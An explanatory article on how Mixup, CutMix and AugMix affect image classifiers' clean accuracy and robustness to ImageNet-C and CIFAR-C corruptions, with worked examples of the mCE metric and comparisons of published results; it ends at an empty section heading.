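# Why some image mixing methods improve clean accuracy but not corruption robustness

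## Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and the measurement of corruption robustness

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Its clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test photographs that it labels correctly. Its corruption robustness is how well it keeps that accuracy when the test photographs suffer from noise, blur, bad weather or digital processing that did not occur in its training data. A change in training can improve one without the other, and three techniques that blend training images differ in their effects. CutMix pastes a piece of one photograph into another, which improves clean accuracy but barely changes average error on corrupted photographs. Mixup averages two photographs and helps against some corruptions but hardly against others. AugMix averages several altered versions of a single photograph and helps against a wider range of corruptions.

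Nearly all the measurements use one of three public collections. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and 50,000 photographs for testing. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 hold colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in 10 and 100 categories, each with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Mixup, CutMix and AugMix date from 2017 to 2019. *OA-CutMix* (2026), which proposes a correction to CutMix's labels, reports that CutMix remains in routine use.

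### Data augmentation

During training, a network receives an image and outputs a probability for each category. A loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the label, normally a list with 1 for the true category and 0 for all others, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the loss. A large network can bring the loss close to zero by memorising its training images, which does little to improve its predictions on new images.

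Data augmentation counters this by also training on altered copies. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, describe it as drawing extra examples from a neighbourhood that a person defines around each real one, such as its mirror images, slight rotations and mild changes of scale. Defining the neighbourhood takes some knowledge of the data, since a mirrored dog is still a dog but a mirrored "b" is a "d". Random cropping and mirroring are so common that papers count them as part of the baseline. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, trained the same large network on CIFAR-100 and got a clean error of 16.45% with them and 21.83% without.

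### How the three methods blend images

Mixup departs from this recipe by stepping outside the single image. It takes two training images x₁ and x₂ at random, with labels y₁ and y₂, and trains on

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first line works pixel by pixel, so the result looks like a double exposure. For every blend the algorithm draws a fresh λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. At α = 1 every value is equally likely. At α = 0.2 the draws pile up at both ends, and in about two cases out of three one of the images gets more than 90% of the weight.

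Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped, while large values made the network underfit the training data. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) trained for longer and chose α = 1 for their Mixup baseline on ImageNet. "Mixup" can therefore mean quite different amounts of blending in different papers.

CutMix builds on Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image so that the network cannot rely on one distinctive detail, such as a dog's head. Blank pixels provide no information for training, so CutMix instead fills a rectangle with the same region of another training image. For an image of width W and height H, the rectangle has sides W√(1 − λ) and H√(1 − λ), so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image. The label gives weight λ to the class of the background image and 1 − λ to the class of the patch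 image. Yun and colleagues drew λ uniformly between 0 and 1.

The rectangle's centre can fall anywhere in the picture, so part of the rectangle may lie outside it. When that happens, the code resets λ so that the label matches the pixels the network receives. On a CIFAR picture with λ = 0.75, for example, the rectangle measures 16 by 16 pixels. If its centre lands on a corner of the picture, only an 8 by 8 piece fits inside. That piece covers 64 of the 1,024 pixels, so λ becomes 1 − 64/1,024, or about 0.94.

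*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) needs only one image. It uses simple operations borrowed from *AutoAugment* (2018), an earlier method that automatically searched for good combinations of them. These operations include rotating, shifting, posterizing (reducing the number of brightness levels) and solarizing (inverting every pixel above a threshold).

1. Build three chains, each of one, two or three randomly chosen operations, and apply each chain to the original image.
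2. Draw three positive weights that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution (the extension of the Beta distribution to more than two shares), and average the three results with those weights.
3. Draw a number m from a Beta distribution, and blend: m times the original plus 1 − m times the average from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for a second, different blend of the same image.

The network then processes the original and both blends. The ordinary loss compares its prediction for the original with the original's label, which stays at 100%. A second term, the consistency loss, penalises disagreement among the three predictions. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence (a distance-like measure between distributions) of the three predictions from their average. With only two categories, if the network gives "dog" 90%, 70% and 80% on the three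 versions, the penalty is about 0.02. If it gives 90%, 90% and 10%, the penalty is about 0.33, and if all three agree it is zero.

### One example by hand

In this example, a dog picture and a cat picture each have four grey pixels in a two-by-two grid, where 0 is black and 255 is white. Real images have three colour values per pixel, and the same arithmetic applies to each. The dog is the first image, and λ = 0.75.

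For Mixup, the top left pixel becomes 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160, and the other pixels are calculated the same way. For CutMix, the patch has side length 2 × √0.25 = 1, so it covers one pixel, which we take to be the bottom right one.

AugMix has no λ of this kind. The nearest equivalent is m, the weight on the original image, which is 0.75 here. The first chain shifts the dog one pixel to the right and fills the gap with black, giving 0, 200, 0, 160 (top row, then bottom row). The second solarizes at a threshold of 128, giving 55, 75, 95, 40. The third stretches the contrast until the darkest pixel is black and the lightest white, then posterizes to four levels, giving 192, 192, 128, 0. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the chains average to about 99, 147, 89 and 48. Adding 0.75 of the original to 0.25 of this average gives the last row of the table.

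| Image | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 200 | 180 | 160 | 40 | 100% dog |
| Cat | 40 | 60 | 80 | 120 | 100% cat |
| Mixup | 160 | 150 | 140 | 60 | 75% dog, 25% cat |
| CutMix | 200 | 180 | 160 | 120 | 75% dog, 25% cat |
| AugMix | 175 | 172 | 142 | 42 | 100% dog |

Mixup and CutMix produce the same label here but different pixels. Mixup takes a weighted average of the two pictures at every pixel, while CutMix copies each pixel from one of them. AugMix mixes only altered copies of a single picture, so its row contains nothing from the cat picture.

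Mixup and CutMix combine two images that usually belong to different classes, because a random partner has the same class about one time in ten on CIFAR-10 and one time in a thousand on ImageNet. Mixing across classes seems to matter for clean accuracy, at least with Mixup, since Zhang and colleagues did not get the gains when they mixed only images with the same label. AugMix combines versions of a single image, and its designers assume that the mixed image still shows the same thing as the original.

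### ImageNet-C and the CIFAR-C sets

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of corruption robustness. Programs apply 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into four families, to the ImageNet validation photographs. Each corruption is applied at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images.

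| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
| Weather | snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation (small regions stretched or squeezed), pixelation, JPEG compression |

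The severities range from barely noticeable to extreme, and the programs randomize the effects, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich built CIFAR-10-C in the same way, and CIFAR-100-C follows the same scheme. They also supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for researchers to tune on. Some papers, such as *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023), nevertheless average over all nineteen corruptions, so their figures are not comparable with those for the usual fifteen.

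The test is only useful if the corruptions are new to the model, so Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on them. For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout from the list of operations they borrowed, and they used no noise or blur. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining operations are different enough from the test corruptions, and a second set of corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar, was created partly to settle the question.

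Corruption robustness in this sense is an average over kinds of damage that don't depend on the classifier. Adversarial robustness concerns tiny changes computed to fool one particular network, so the word "robustness" alone can mislead. The CutMix abstract claims better robustness against input corruptions, but the tests behind the claim used adversarial changes, photographs with regions blanked out, and blends of two photographs, not ImageNet-C.

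### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a raw average would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012 with a clean error of 43.5%. Write E(s, c) for a classifier's error on corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) for AlexNet's. The corruption error, or CE, is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

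and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values. Papers print both as percentages. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, lower is better, and a classifier that does worse than AlexNet can exceed 100.

AlexNet's published error, averaged over the severities, is 88.6% for Gaussian noise and 56.5% for brightness. Suppose a new classifier gets 40, 50, 65, 80 and 95% of images wrong at the five levels of Gaussian noise. Its average error is 66%, and its CE is 66/88.6, or 74.5%. If its errors for brightness are 26, 28, 30, 34 and 40%, the average is 31.6% and the CE is 55.9%. If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be 65.2%. Multiplying a CE by AlexNet's error gives the classifier's own average error. The ResNet-50 (a widely used 50-layer network) that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested has CEs of 80% and 57% on these two corruptions, so it misclassified about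 71% of the noisy images and 32% of the brightened ones.

Because CE divides a model's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, cutting the error by five percentage points lowers the CE by 5.6 points for Gaussian noise but by 8.8 for brightness, where AlexNet's error is smaller. The same cut in error therefore lowers mCE more when it comes on a corruption that is easier for AlexNet.

By custom, most papers report the plain average error over corruptions and severities on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, without dividing by a baseline's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that they follow a convention when they normalise on ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, including an imaginary one that is always wrong, which turns the mCE into a plain average. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) does normalise CIFAR-10-C, with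 an ordinarily trained network as the baseline, and one of its results shows that normalising can change which network looks more robust. A network there has an average error of 19.1% on the corrupted images against the baseline's 22.7%, yet its mCE is 108, which is worse than the baseline's 100. It must have done worse than the baseline on corruptions where the baseline made few errors, since a small increase in error there produces a large ratio.

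Baselines also differ between papers. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich and 80.6 in the AugMix paper, although its clean error is 23.9% in both. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have prepared ImageNet-C with slightly different pipelines, which may explain some of the gap. A difference of three or four points between methods means little unless both figures come from the same set of experiments.

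### Absolute and relative robustness

A low corruption error can simply reflect a classifier that is good at everything. To isolate the damage that corruption does, one can subtract the clean error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses the plain difference:

relative measure = average error on corrupted images − clean error

Hendrycks and Dietterich compute the same difference for each corruption and divide it by AlexNet's. On Gaussian noise, their ResNet-50's error rises 47.0 points, from 23.9% to about 70.9%, and AlexNet's rises 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The relative CE is 47.0/45.1, or 104%. Over all 15 corruptions, the ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. It makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images but loses slightly more accuracy to the corruption. They concluded that several years of better network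 designs had barely changed robustness itself, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better overall accuracy.

The same split can arise when only the training method changes. With invented numbers:

| Model | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary training | 24% | 60% | 36 points |
| B, new augmentation | 21% | 59% | 38 points |
| C, poorly trained | 30% | 62% | 32 points |

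Suppose model B is three points more accurate than model A on clean images and one point more accurate on corrupted images. B is more robust if robustness means making fewer errors under corruption, but less robust if it means a smaller drop from clean to corrupted accuracy, because B's drop is two points larger. B is the better choice for classifying foggy photographs, since it makes fewer mistakes on them. But its smaller gain on corrupted images is a reason to doubt that the augmentation taught the network anything about fog.

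The difference between corrupted and clean error is a poor guide to robustness on its own. Model C has the smallest difference in the table but the highest error on both clean and corrupted images, and random guessing would give a difference of zero. Methods like CutMix mainly affect clean error, so judging them requires looking at both errors.

### Spatial frequency

Several explanations of the differences between the three methods rely on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. In a photo of a man in a striped woollen jumper near a window, the gradual change in light across his shoulders is a low frequency, the stripes are a middle frequency, and the weave of the wool is a high frequency. If he is seen from across the street, the weave disappears first and the stripes next, while the shading remains visible. Sharp outlines also contain high frequencies,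 because brightness changes abruptly there, within a pixel or two.

The four-pixel rows 100, 100, 200, 200 and 100, 200, 100, 200 have the same average, but the second varies faster. Blurring them by averaging each neighbouring pair turns the first into 100, 150, 200, which keeps the step from dark to light, and the second into 150, 150, 150, which has no pattern left. Blur therefore removes high frequencies and preserves low ones, while pixel-by-pixel noise adds fine variation that was not in the scene.

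The Fourier transform makes this exact by rewriting an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own frequency and direction. A 32 by 32 pixel image needs 32 × 32 patterns, and the one with the highest frequency goes from dark to light and back every two pixels. In ordinary photographs, most of the strength is in the low-frequency patterns. Researchers make a Fourier heat map by adding the patterns to test images one at a time and recording a classifier's error for each. The map shows which frequencies raise the error and which have little effect.

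## What CutMix, Mixup and AugMix do to errors on corrupted images

CutMix raises clean accuracy but does little for corrupted images. Mixup, which also blends two photographs and their labels, had a lower average error on corrupted images than ordinary training in each of nine comparisons published between 2019 and 2026, although it hardly helped against some corruptions. AugMix helped against every corruption. It beat Mixup by a very large margin on the CIFAR sets, but on ImageNet it led by under two points in one direct comparison and did worse than Mixup in another.

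### CutMix and Mixup on ImageNet

The most useful ImageNet comparison of CutMix and Mixup is in a 2019 workshop paper by Chun and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50 networks with the scheme Yun and colleagues had used for CutMix, changing only the technique meant to stop the network from memorising its training images. They measured each network's error on clean photographs and on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
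|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.68 | 78.58 | 86.63 | 64.99 | 80.24 | 77.55 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 80.88 | 84.87 | 64.11 | 83.95 | 78.29 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 73.09 | 81.49 | 58.83 | 74.42 | 71.88 |

The paper's caption calls the four family columns top-1 errors, which would make them the plain share of images classified wrongly. The arithmetic points to something else. Noise has three corruptions and the other families have four each, and for standard training

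(3 × 78.58 + 4 × 86.63 + 4 × 64.99 + 4 × 80.24) / 15 = 77.55

which is exactly the mCE. The other two rows work out in the same way. The columns must therefore hold CEs, so the 86.63 for blur does not mean that the network got 87% of the blurred photographs wrong.

CutMix lowered clean error by 2.08 points, nearly twice as much as Mixup did, but its mCE rose by 0.74. The rise was small because larger changes partly cancelled out. Compared with standard training, CutMix was 2.30 points worse on noise and 3.71 points worse on the digital corruptions, but 1.76 points better on blur and 0.88 better on weather. Chun and colleagues give one figure per method and don't show how much it would vary between training runs, so a change of 0.74 is best treated as no change. The increase on the digital corruptions is harder to dismiss, though it also comes from a single figure. CutMix did help when a black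 square covered the middle of the photograph, a kind of damage that ImageNet-C does not contain.

Mixup improved all four families by similar amounts: 5.49 points on noise, 5.14 on blur, 6.16 on weather and 5.82 on digital corruptions. Its mCE fell by 5.67.

Better overall accuracy explains only part of this fall. Mixup's clean error fell by 1.10 points. An equal fall on every corruption would lower the CE by 1.2 points for Gaussian noise and 1.9 points for brightness, at most about a third of Mixup's improvement. The same calculation for CutMix predicts a fall in CE of between 2.3 and 3.7 points, but its mCE rose. The CutMix network lost more accuracy to corruption than the standard network did.

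CutMix gained two points on clean photographs, which is substantial for a change in the training images alone, but the gain disappeared on corrupted ones. This is odd because mCE fell along with clean error in Hendrycks and Dietterich's comparison of network designs.

How much CutMix improves clean accuracy depends on the network and how long it trains. *AutoMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained networks of several sizes on ImageNet for 100 and 300 epochs (passes through the training images). After 100 epochs, CutMix lowered the clean accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet from 70.04% to 68.95%. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.83% to 77.17% after 100 epochs, and from 77.35% to 78.69% after 300. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, gained 1.71 points after only 100 epochs. Networks that are small or trained briefly seem to have trouble fitting the mixed images, which is consistent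 with the underfitting that Zhang and colleagues saw when they mixed ImageNet photographs heavily. The 2.08-point gain in the table above is at the high end for a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix.

### Mixup's gains by corruption

Averages over a family of corruptions can hide differences between them, but a 2021 comparison gives figures for each corruption. It started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 90 more epochs with each method separately, because such methods may need extra training to take effect. Its version of AugMix used the blended images but left out the consistency loss. Clean error and mCE were 23.9% and 78.2 for standard training, 22.7% and 72.7 for Mixup, 22.9% and 77.8 for CutMix, and 22.8% and 71.0 for AugMix. CutMix again lowered clean error, here by one point, but barely changed mCE.

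In the comparison's detailed figures, the CutMix row repeats the standard network's 15 numbers exactly. Those numbers average 78.3, which fits the standard network's 78.2 but not CutMix's 77.8. The row is almost certainly a copying mistake, so the table below omits it. The last two columns come from the ImageNet experiment of Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained from scratch and used the consistency loss.

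| Corruption (CE) | Standard, 2021 | Mixup, 2021 | AugMix without consistency loss, 2021 | Standard, 2019 | AugMix with consistency loss, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78 | 69 | 69 | 79 | 65 |
| Shot noise | 80 | 72 | 70 | 80 | 66 |
| Impulse noise | 80 | 73 | 70 | 82 | 67 |
| Defocus blur | 79 | 76 | 72 | 82 | 70 |
| Glass blur | 90 | 90 | 88 | 90 | 80 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 74 | 84 | 66 |
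| Zoom blur | 80 | 78 | 71 | 80 | 66 |
| Snow | 80 | 73 | 73 | 86 | 75 |
| Frost | 78 | 68 | 74 | 81 | 72 |
| Fog | 69 | 62 | 58 | 75 | 67 |
| Brightness | 62 | 59 | 58 | 65 | 58 |
| Contrast | 75 | 64 | 59 | 79 | 58 |
| Elastic transformation | 88 | 86 | 85 | 91 | 79 |
| Pixelation | 76 | 71 | 73 | 77 | 69 |
| JPEG compression | 78 | 73 | 72 | 80 | 69 |

Compared with standard training, Mixup lowered errors by a total of 83 points across the 15 corruptions. Snow, frost, fog, contrast and the three kinds of noise accounted for 59 of those points. The largest drops were on contrast, from 75 to 64, and frost, from 78 to 68. The four blurs and elastic transformation, which all smear or displace detail, accounted for only 11 points. The error stayed at 90 on glass blur, and fell from 80 to 78 on zoom blur and from 88 to 86 on elastic transformation.

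In the 2021 comparison, Mixup gained an average of 8.0 points on noise and 2.3 on blur, whereas Chun and colleagues' Mixup network gained about as much on blur as on noise. The training differed, with one experiment starting from an already trained network, and the two may also have blended the images to different degrees. Mixup's weakness on blur is therefore less certain than its overall gain, which was almost the same in both experiments (5.7 points of mCE in 2019 and 5.5 in 2021).

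Multiplying the CEs in two of these rows by AlexNet's errors gives plain error rates. On Gaussian noise, the standard network misclassified about 69.1% of the photographs and the Mixup network about 61.1%. Subtracting the clean errors leaves a drop in accuracy of 45.2 points for the standard network and 38.4 for Mixup, so Mixup made the network considerably less sensitive to noise. On brightened photographs, the errors were about 35.0% and 33.3%, and the drops were 11.1 and 10.6 points. The published CEs are whole numbers, and rounding alone could produce the half-point difference between those drops. Nearly all of Mixup's apparent gain on brightness is therefore the same improvement it made on clean photographs.

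AugMix's gains are spread more widely. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, every corruption improved by at least 7 points, including contrast by 21 and motion blur by 18. The 2021 version, without the consistency loss, improved glass blur, frost, brightness, elastic transformation and pixelation by four points or fewer. Its CE on frost was 74, compared with 68 for Mixup. Relative to Mixup in the same experiment, it did best on blur, where its CE was four points lower on average, and the two were level on weather.

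### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The CIFAR experiments take less compute, so there are more of them. Papers report their results as plain error rates, which makes the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy easy to calculate. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each method. The table gives the clean error followed by the average error on CIFAR-10-C, in percent.

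| Network | Standard | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 6.1 / 30.8 | 6.3 / 24.6 | 6.4 / 31.3 | 6.5 / 15.0 |
| DenseNet | 5.8 / 30.7 | 5.5 / 24.6 | 5.3 / 33.5 | 4.9 / 12.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 5.2 / 26.9 | 4.9 / 22.3 | 4.6 / 27.1 | 4.9 / 11.2 |
| ResNeXt | 4.3 / 27.5 | 4.2 / 22.6 | 3.9 / 29.5 | 4.2 / 10.9 |
| Mean of the four | 5.4 / 29.0 | 5.2 / 23.5 | 5.0 / 30.3 | 5.1 / 12.5 |

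CutMix, Mixup and AugMix had average clean errors within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, but their errors on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C ranged from 12.5% to 30.3%. Their differences on corrupted images therefore have almost nothing to do with clean accuracy.

None of the three methods improved the All Convolutional Network's clean error, but Mixup lowered its error on corrupted images by 6.2 points and AugMix more than halved it. On the other three networks, CutMix had a lower clean error than standard training but a higher corrupted error. With ResNeXt, for example, CutMix's clean error was 0.4 points lower and its corrupted error 2.0 points higher. The clean difference is 40 of the 10,000 test images. The corrupted difference is about 15,000 images, because CIFAR-10-C has 75 corrupted versions of each test image, but versions of the same image are not independent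 tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that AugMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption at every severity, not just on average.

On CIFAR-100-C, the same four networks had mean errors of 55.6% with standard training, 52.6% with Mixup, 55.5% with CutMix and 38.3% with AugMix. CutMix made almost no difference on average because three of the four networks did slightly better with it and ResNeXt did slightly worse.

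Other groups have found CutMix more harmful on CIFAR-100. Chun and colleagues trained PyramidNet-200, a very large network for images this small, for 300 epochs and tested it on their own corrupted version of CIFAR-100, made with the 75 ImageNet-C transformations. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50 for 400 epochs and tested it on CIFAR-100-C, which they describe as having 19 corruptions, so their averages probably include the four extra ones. The 2021 comparison used a Wide ResNet trained for 100 epochs. Each cell gives the clean error, the error on corrupted images and, in brackets, the difference.

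| Experiment on CIFAR-100 | Standard | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet-200, 2019 | 16.45 / 45.11 (28.66) | 15.63 / 42.81 (27.18) | 14.23 / 49.83 (35.60) | – |
| ResNeXt-50, 2021 | 19.76 / 48.29 (28.53) | 17.56 / 41.90 (24.34) | 18.91 / 50.68 (31.77) | 18.82 / 33.46 (14.64) |
| Wide ResNet, 2021 | 21.3 / 50.0 (28.7) | 21.1 / 48.0 (26.9) | 20.3 / 51.5 (31.2) | 20.6 / 35.4 (14.8) |

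CutMix lowered clean error and raised corrupted error in all three experiments. The effect was largest in the PyramidNet-200, where clean error fell by 2.2 points and corrupted error rose by 4.7 points. That network has the best clean accuracy in the table, so poor training doesn't explain CutMix's effect on corrupted images. But the effect does depend on the rest of the training. When Chun and colleagues combined CutMix with ShakeDrop, which adds random noise to the network's internal calculations during training, corrupted error fell to 43.36%, below the standard network's.

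In the ImageNet experiments, CutMix raised or lowered mCE by less than a point. In the CIFAR experiments, its effect on corrupted images ranged from almost nothing to nearly five points of extra error. It is fair to say that CutMix leaves corruption robustness unchanged on ImageNet, but saying so for CIFAR-100 understates the harm.

The differences in brackets are the relative measure of robustness. Mixup made the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy smaller in every row and CutMix made it larger, by between 2.5 and 6.9 points. In the four-network averages for CIFAR-10, the drop was 23.6 points with standard training, 18.3 with Mixup, 25.3 with CutMix and 7.4 with AugMix. A smaller drop doesn't always mean fewer errors on corrupted images. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. The drop was only 9.9 points, about half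 of Mixup's, but the clean error was 17.3%, more than three times that of the other methods, and the corrupted error was 27.2%, worse than Mixup's 23.5%.

Some of Mixup's advantage could in principle come from differences in training settings. Hendrycks and colleagues, following earlier work on Mixup, used a weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small) of 0.0001 for Mixup and 0.0005 for every other method. This difference is unlikely to explain much, because Liu and colleagues reported a single weight decay for their CIFAR experiments, and Mixup's corrupted error there was still 6.4 points below the standard network's. However, Liu and colleagues tried five values of α for each mixing method and kept the best, which favoured those methods in a different way.

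### AugMix's lead over Mixup

AugMix and Mixup both improve robustness, and the next table compares them in the experiments that tested both. The CIFAR rows are plain errors in percent, and the ImageNet rows are mCEs. A positive lead means AugMix did better.

| Test set | Experiment | Mixup | AugMix | AugMix's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Four networks, 2019 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Wide ResNet, 2021 | 21.0 | 12.4 | 8.6 |
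| CIFAR-100-C | Four networks, 2019 | 52.6 | 38.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Wide ResNet, 2021 | 48.0 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt-50, 2021 | 41.9 | 33.5 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, 2021 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, 2026 | 71.7 | 72.8 | −1.1 |

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make a network's early layers more stable under corruption and tests it on top of several existing training methods. Its baselines include Mixup and AugMix on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 75.7% with standard training, 76.7% with Mixup and 76.2% with AugMix. With standard training, the ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7.

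AugMix's best lead in a direct comparison on ImageNet is 1.7 points of mCE, which is even smaller in plain error, so its lead on the CIFAR sets is at least five times as large.

The ImageNet result in the AugMix paper suggests a much bigger advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 80.6 for standard training and 68.4 for AugMix, with clean error falling from 23.9% to 22.4%. Their ImageNet table does not include Mixup or CutMix, so it cannot show how much better AugMix is than either. Chun and colleagues measured an mCE of 71.88 for Mixup, but this is not directly comparable with AugMix's 68.4 because the two laboratories' standard networks already differ by three points.

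Comparing each method with the standard network from its own experiment avoids that problem:

| ImageNet-C experiment | Fall in mCE with Mixup | Fall in mCE with AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Chun's 2019 workshop paper | 5.7 | – |
| ResNet-50, AugMix paper, 2019 | – | 12.2 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned, 2021 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-50, 2026 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Mixup's improvement stayed between 5.0 and 5.7 points in three experiments spanning seven years, while AugMix's varied by a factor of three. AugMix's improvement seems to depend on training details that matter much less for Mixup.

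The 2021 comparison left out the consistency loss that the AugMix paper used, which probably explains part of the difference between 12.2 and 7.2 points. The missing loss cannot explain why AugMix's lead over Mixup is so much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed it, their Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 11.2% to 13.1%, which was still about nine points below Mixup's 22.3%.

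Hendrycks and colleagues also trained AugMix on ImageNet for longer, 180 epochs compared with 90 in the 2021 comparison. The 2021 comparison started from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, which may change less than one that sees the altered images from the beginning. However, Mixup's gain was as large in the fine-tuned network as in the one that Chun and colleagues trained, so short fine-tuning does not suppress every kind of improvement.

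The standard network in the AugMix experiment also had a higher mCE, 80.6 against 76.7 to 78.2 in the other experiments, which left more room for improvement. But AugMix's final mCE of 68.4 is the lowest of the three, so the weaker baseline explains at most part of its larger improvement.

Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on two other sets of corrupted photographs. ImageNet-3DCC has 12 corruptions that use the three-dimensional layout of the scene to imitate real distortions. ImageNetV2-C applies the usual 15 corruptions to ImageNetV2, a separate collection of test photographs for the same categories. On ImageNet-3DCC the mCE was 73.2 with standard training, 70.3 with AugMix and 70.1 with Mixup. On ImageNetV2-C the figures, in the same order, were 83.1, 79.6 and 78.7. AugMix and Mixup were about equal on the first set and Mixup was slightly ahead on the second, so their close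 result on ImageNet-C does not come from some peculiarity of its photographs.

In all the CIFAR experiments, AugMix is far more robust than Mixup. On ImageNet, both appear to improve mCE by several points, and AugMix can probably do considerably better than Mixup when training is long and includes the consistency loss, but no experiment here compares both methods trained under those conditions.

### Newer training recipes and transformers

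Most of these results come from ordinary convolutional networks with fairly simple training, whereas current practice usually combines several methods. Liu and colleagues describe the recipe for DeiT, a transformer that classifies images by dividing them into patches, as applying either Mixup or CutMix at random. A recipe called RSB does the same for convolutional networks. CutMix's effect on corrupted images therefore matters for many networks that use it as one part of a larger recipe.

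Yang and colleagues tested networks that other groups had trained with stronger augmentation and better optimisation, which gives an idea of what modern training recipes achieve overall.

| Network | Training | Clean error (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Standard | 28.6 | 86.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | Modern recipe | 27.9 | 86.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 24.3 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Modern recipe | 19.3 | 66.5 |
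| ConvNeXt-base | Modern recipe | 16.0 | 53.6 |

The modern recipe lowered the ResNet-50's mCE by 10.2 points, nearly twice as much as Mixup alone. It also lowered clean error by 5.0 points, and an equal fall on every corruption would account for more than half of the mCE improvement, and perhaps most of it. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy from its modern recipe and nothing on ImageNet-C. ConvNeXt-base, a larger and newer convolutional network, has a far lower mCE, but its design, size and training all differ from the ResNet-50's. Such recipes change many things at once, so none of these figures shows how much Mixup or CutMix contributed.

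For transformers, the separate effects of Mixup and CutMix are known only on clean images. Liu and colleagues trained DeiT-S and Swin-T on ImageNet with the DeiT recipe, first with the usual random choice between the two methods and then with each method alone.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Mixup or CutMix at random | Mixup only | CutMix only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 79.80 | 79.65 | 79.78 |
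| Swin-T (transformer) | 81.28 | 81.01 | 81.20 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 82.10 | 80.88 | 81.57 |

The choice of mixing method changed each transformer's clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points, which gives little reason to prefer one method to another. Mixup, CutMix and AugMix also had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their errors on corrupted images differed widely. Liu and colleagues tested corruption robustness only with a convolutional ResNeXt-50, so their results leave open whether the same happens in transformers.

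Yang and colleagues tested transformers on corrupted photographs, using a subset of 100 ImageNet categories. ViT-Tiny had a clean accuracy of 84.5% and an mCE of 76.2. MobileViT-S, which is designed for mobile devices, was slightly more accurate on clean photographs, at 85.4%, but had a much worse mCE of 88.8. Transformers with similar clean accuracy can therefore differ by more than 12 points of mCE, which is more than any mixing method changed the mCE of a ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues varied their own method and kept the image mixing fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how CutMix or Mixup affected these networks. The evidence that CutMix fails to improve corruption robustness still comes from convolutional networks.

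## Sensitivity to spatial frequency

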